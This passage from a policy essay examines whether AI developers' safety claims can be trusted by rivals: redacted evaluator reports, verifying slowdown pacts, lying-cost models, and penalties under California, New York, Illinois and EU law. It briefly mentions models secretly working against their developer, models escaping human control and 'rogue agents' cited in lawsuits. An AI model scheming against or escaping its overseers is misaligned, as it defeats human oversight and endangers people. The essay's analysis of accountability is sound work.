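
### When redactions hide the evidence

METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk in November, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to thezvi, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might stop progress from speeding up further.

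Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he thought publishing what drives the acceleration would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

His argument is reasonable, but its effect on competitors is awkward. They are the readers Anthropic most wants to hide this evidence from, but also the ones an independent report might persuade to slow down. They have learned that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as it used to, but not how, which may make them hurry.

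METR reduces the damage from redactions by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so competitors can see where the gaps are even though they can't fill them. Cotra accepts that people will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants outsiders to be able to judge the evaluators' reasoning. Published evidence also makes lenient evaluators easier to spot. After the November redactions, competitors have to trust METR's judgement where the evidence was hardest to interpret. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

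Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary. Competitors would still have to trust the conclusions, but they would know that someone with the power to act had read the evidence.

Redactions are a smaller problem when a rival wants to know whether a company was careful. An evaluator can usually state whether the company completed its tests before a launch, or restricted access to its weights, without explaining how to train a better model. Redactions do the most harm when safety depends on the training method.

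### Could evaluators make a slowdown verifiable?

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". He argues that companies will not slow down together unless each can confirm that the others are doing so, and that only someone inside a company can confirm that it is. His case is strong, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model restraint depends on how soon a company discovers that its rival has sped up.

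The November assessment gives some idea of how quickly evaluators could raise the alarm. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR described three unreleased Anthropic models. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. A competitor that relied on METR's report would have learned about the July model more than three months after its training ended, and about the latest one within about two months. METR also examined training compute and headcount, where a secret acceleration would probably show up.

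A team policing an agreement, which METR was not trying to do, could report monthly. It would need to publish little more than whether the company had stayed within the agreed limits, so trade secrets would be less of an obstacle. OpenAI's current engagements couldn't do this because none of them covers the company's overall pace.

Evaluators can solve only part of the problem. All the companies in the agreement would have to admit them, and a single refusal could undermine the agreement for the rest. The evaluators' first report could also end the agreement if it showed a rival pulling ahead, when the companies might have kept to it a little longer without that information.

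### What a rival could still doubt

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Evaluators then publish a favourable report, which they would do for 95% of careful companies. If they would also clear 30% of careless companies, the rival's estimate that the developer is careful rises to 76%. If they would clear 70%, perhaps because the company restricts whom they can talk to, it rises only to 58%. In the stag hunt example, the rival needed to be two thirds sure before being careful itself. A favourable report can make it that sure only if the evaluators would catch more than half of careless companies, and nobody has measured how many they catch.

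A company may also change after the evaluators have looked. If a careful developer has a 2% chance of abandoning its safeguards each month, a rival's estimate of 76% falls below two thirds in seven months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

An evaluator's report may also cover less than its readers assume. If Apollo Research concludes that OpenAI's models aren't secretly working against the company, competitors learn something important about the models but almost nothing about whether OpenAI would withhold a model over safety concerns. Researchers also have no settled way of measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so even an honest, thorough evaluator with full access could be wrong.

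Such doubts can arise quickly. When METR published its favourable finding about Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, Anthropic had already finished training at least two more.

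## Do legal penalties for false statements make safety claims credible?

A developer that fears a penalty for lying may avoid claiming safety work it hasn't done. Competitors could then give more weight to the claims developers still make, even without seeing the evidence. California has penalised false statements about catastrophic AI risk since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. How much these laws help a rival depends on the size of the penalty and the chance that somebody discovers the lie.

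### Exaggeration that a rival can correct

Cheap-talk models assume that lying has no direct downside for the speaker, and models of verifiable disclosure assume that lying is impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) covers the cases in between, where a speaker can lie but each further exaggeration adds a larger downside than the last. The downside could be a penalty after a random audit, the effort of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying.

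Suppose a developer runs a share *t* of the recommended tests and wants its rival's estimate of that share to be 0.25 too high. When lying carried no penalty, the rival learned nothing from the developer's message. The table applies Kartik's model to the same developer. Under the lighter penalty for lying, overstating *t* by 0.1 is as bad for the developer as an estimate 0.1 away from the one it wants. The heavier penalty is four times as large.

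| Share of tests the developer really runs | Its claim, lighter lying cost | Its claim, heavier lying cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 16% |
| 30% | 52% | 36% |
| 50% | 74% | 56% |
| Point above which every developer claims 100% | 66% | 90% |

Developers still exaggerate when false statements are penalized, but a rival that knows the penalty can work out the true figure from the claim. Under the lighter penalty, a claim of 52% implies a true figure of 30%. This correction fails with cheap talk because developers can exaggerate further to offset it, but here the added penalty would outweigh the gain.

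In the model, if a developer runs 30% of the tests and says so, its rival assumes it has exaggerated and infers that it ran only 13%. The developer therefore has to exaggerate to avoid being underestimated. Claims also stop being informative near the top of the range, because no developer can claim more than 100%. Under the lighter penalty, a company that runs 70% of the tests and one that runs all of them both claim 100%.

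A rival needs to know how heavy a penalty the developer faces for lying, and it may get this wrong. If it assumed the heavier penalty when the lighter one applied, it would infer from the claim of 52% that the true figure was 46%.

Kartik's model has some experimental support. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let people send free messages, spend money to be believed, or do both. Senders preferred free messages, and those with the best news began spending money only as their interests diverged further from the listener's. Kartik's model fitted the results best.

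### How many careless developers must a law deter?

In the stag hunt example, a claim to be careful persuades the listener only if at least half of the careless developers don't make it. Let *d* be the share of them that a penalty deters. If every careful developer still makes the claim, it lifts the listener's estimate from 1/2 to the 2/3 threshold when

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *d*)) ≥ 2/3

which means that *d* must be at least 0.5. A law can therefore make the claim believable while half of the careless developers go on lying. A listener that started out thinking only one developer in three was careful would need the law to deter three quarters of the careless ones.

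A penalty can also deter careful developers, who may worry that an honest mistake will look like a lie. If a quarter of careful developers stopped making the claim, the law would have to deter 62.5% of careless ones, because some of the developers who stayed silent would be careful. An exception for honest mistakes reduces this problem.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a false claim is worth between $0 and $100 million to a careless developer, with every value equally likely. A developer lies if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Deterring half of the careless developers therefore takes an expected penalty of $50 million. If only one lie in ten leads to a penalty, the penalty has to be $500 million.

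### What the new laws punish

California's Senate Bill 53 bans two kinds of false or misleading statements by AI developers, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, also may not misrepresent whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

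The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model escaping control. This definition excludes false claims about how a chatbot treats distressed teenagers but probably covers false claims about the containment of a model that can carry out major cyberattacks.

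Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and allows only the state's attorney general to sue. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty, so a pause commitment in the framework is legally binding while it remains there. But the company can change the framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The penalty section mentions only large developers, so a smaller company that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this penalty.

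New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same two bans and the same exception (bill text, New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois's law also penalises false statements and breaches of a company's own framework, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the act's rules, or for giving incorrect or misleading information when the Commission requests it. A false press release is not by itself grounds for a fine.

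| Law | Penalties available from | Maximum | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.6% | 0.015% |
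| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.6% | 0.015% |

(The New York and Illinois percentages use the higher maximum.)

In the example above, if one lie in ten led to a penalty, California's maximum penalty would deter only careless developers that stood to gain less than $100,000 from lying, or about one in a thousand. A rival's estimate would stay at about 50%. The EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, which would deter 60% of the careless developers and raise the estimate to 71%.

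California legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million late in the process and added the good-faith exception, according to a legislative analysis. In this example, a $10 million maximum would have deterred only one careless developer in a hundred. A company that repeated a lie could be fined several times, but its total fines would approach the EU's maximum only after hundreds of violations.

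### Who would find out?

A small penalty can still matter if it is nearly certain, but California's penalty is not. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

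Whistleblowers have weaker protection than the bill's sponsors first proposed. Late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*), and contractors lost their protection altogether. This matters because few people may know that a company skipped a safeguard, and some of them may be contractors.

Other parts of the law help investigators more than rivals. A company that redacts a published safety document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years, so the attorney general could later compare the two versions. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but these are confidential, so competitors can't read them. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymous,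 combined information about serious incidents.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which must describe any material departures from the framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

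If audits raised the chance of a penalty from 10% to 50%, the expected fine for a lie under Illinois's higher maximum would be $1.5 million. That is still small, but a published finding that a company had broken its own rules would probably do it far more damage by driving away customers and staff. The audit report would also be more useful to rivals than the fine, because it describes what the company did. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the doubts about voluntary evaluators remain.

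### Consumers, investors and competitors in court

General law can impose much larger penalties than the AI statutes. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts under consumer protection law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the complaints as alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

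Most of the eight US states' allegations against OpenAI concern medical advice, self-harm and emotional dependence, from which a competitor can learn little about how OpenAI handles its most dangerous models. But the states also say that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, and they cite its rogue agents, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. They want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports. Arkansas also wants restrictions on developing self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

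Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* notes that the attorneys general come from both parties, which makes the legal threat less dependent on the next election. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face. Florida had already sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, so an executive may have to answer personally for a company's claims.

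In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. That is 18,000 times California's maximum penalty for one false statement about catastrophic risk, although the settlement covered harm to users as well as what Meta had told them.

Investors may have an even stronger claim. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly offered shares can recover losses if the offering document contained a material misstatement, and they don't have to prove that the company knew it was false. If a company sold $30 billion of shares and the price fell 20% when the truth came out, its liability could approach $6 billion. Anthropic has sold shares to the public and OpenAI is preparing to, so competitors can look to prospectuses as well as system cards. A prospectus has to warn buyers about risks, and a company has good reason to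 be more candid there than in a system card.

Investors have sued successfully over safety claims. After an explosion killed 29 miners at one of Massey Energy's coal mines in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record, including its accident rate. A federal court let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. In 2019, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the insurer Cigna over general statements that it had policies for complying with the rules, because the court thought no reasonable investor would rely on anything so generic. A developer could therefore face more legal risk from publishing a number than from promising to take safety seriously.

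California and Illinois leave enforcement of their AI laws to the state, but the federal Lanham Act lets a company sue a rival whose false advertising costs it business. A developer suing over a false safety claim would have to show that the claim was advertising and that it lost customers because of it. The rival's lawyers could also ask for the developer's own safety records, which few developers are likely to welcome.

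The White House accord of September 2026 does not legally require signatories to set up the internal controls or outside audits it describes, so a rival learns very little from a signature. But a signatory that falsely tells customers it has set them up could face a claim under consumer law. If the statement is about catastrophic risk, California's ban on such false statements could also apply.

The Federal Trade Commission has long pursued companies in this way for breaking privacy policies they often wrote voluntarily. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order by deceiving users about privacy. A rival should therefore give more weight to what signatories later claim to have done under the accord than to their signatures.

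### Do penalties make policies vaguer?

A company can avoid penalties by making vaguer promises. If its framework says that no more than 50 employees can copy a model's weights, an investigator can count them, but almost nothing would clearly violate a promise of "appropriate access controls". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on whether OpenAI's wording was ambiguous, so developers and their lawyers have already seen how much the wording can matter.

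California's law does little to prevent this. It requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the internal use of models, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. New York's law requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, treats the right level of detail as a question the state still has to settle.

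The best evidence that penalties lead to vaguer documents is Anthropic's decision to publish a less detailed framework for the California law and keep its detailed policy voluntary. The company can now break a promise in the voluntary policy without facing the penalty for breaking its framework. But the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers more than the framework, so Anthropic could still face a penalty if it skipped a safeguard promised in the voluntary policy and then falsely claimed to have applied it.

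One company's choice is weak evidence of a general effect, and Stelling and colleagues had already found most frameworks vague in 2025, before anyone could be fined for breaking them. Some companies may have become more precise since, now that outsiders read these documents as legal commitments. New York's stricter wording should help to separate the effect of the penalties from that of California's undemanding text. If large developers' frameworks become more specific after January 2027, California's text contributed more to the vagueness than the penalties did.

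Kartik also considers speakers who can be vague or say nothing without penalty. When the penalties for lying are severe, listeners still learn a lot, because they become suspicious of anyone who is vague. A rival can treat a vague framework with the same suspicion, but only if the company could have been specific without revealing security details or trade secrets, since otherwise careful companies will be vague too.

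### Developers beyond the law's reach

How much a legal penalty adds to a claim's credibility depends on where the developer making the claim can be penalized. American law can make OpenAI's claims somewhat more believable to a Chinese developer, but it does much less to make a Chinese developer's claims believable to OpenAI.

A foreign company with American customers could fall under both the California and New York laws. California's isn't explicitly limited to companies based there, and New York's covers models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York", as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out. But a state would struggle to collect a penalty or obtain internal records from a company with no staff or property in the United States. A company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download may not need an American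 office.

These state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that reached similar abilities with less computing power would escape them. The EU's fines also apply to foreign providers that offer their models in Europe, and a company with large European sales has more to lose there.

This is a serious weakness for an agreement to slow AI development. If a developer must believe that all four of its rivals are careful before it slows down, and the law gives it reason to believe only three of them, doubt about the fourth can still keep it from slowing down.

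### No penalty yet

No regulator or court appears to have penalised a frontier developer for a false safety statement under any of these laws by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the European Commission had been able to issue fines for only four months. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but there has been no judgment, and the allegations in the eight states' suits remain unproven.

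California's Senate Bill 53 may not survive in its present form. The federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, and an executive order of December 2025 called for a uniform national policy. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said in February that it was too early to judge the law's effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A developer that expects federal law to replace the state law before any case reaches judgment has less reason to fear the state law.

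Competitors therefore have to guess how likely a liar is to be penalized. In the earlier example, the EU's $600 million maximum penalty persuades a listener if one lie in ten is punished, but not if one in twenty is, because it then deters only 30% of careless developers. A first successful case, even for $1 million, would give competitors some evidence that a regulator can discover a false claim about internal practice and prove it in court.
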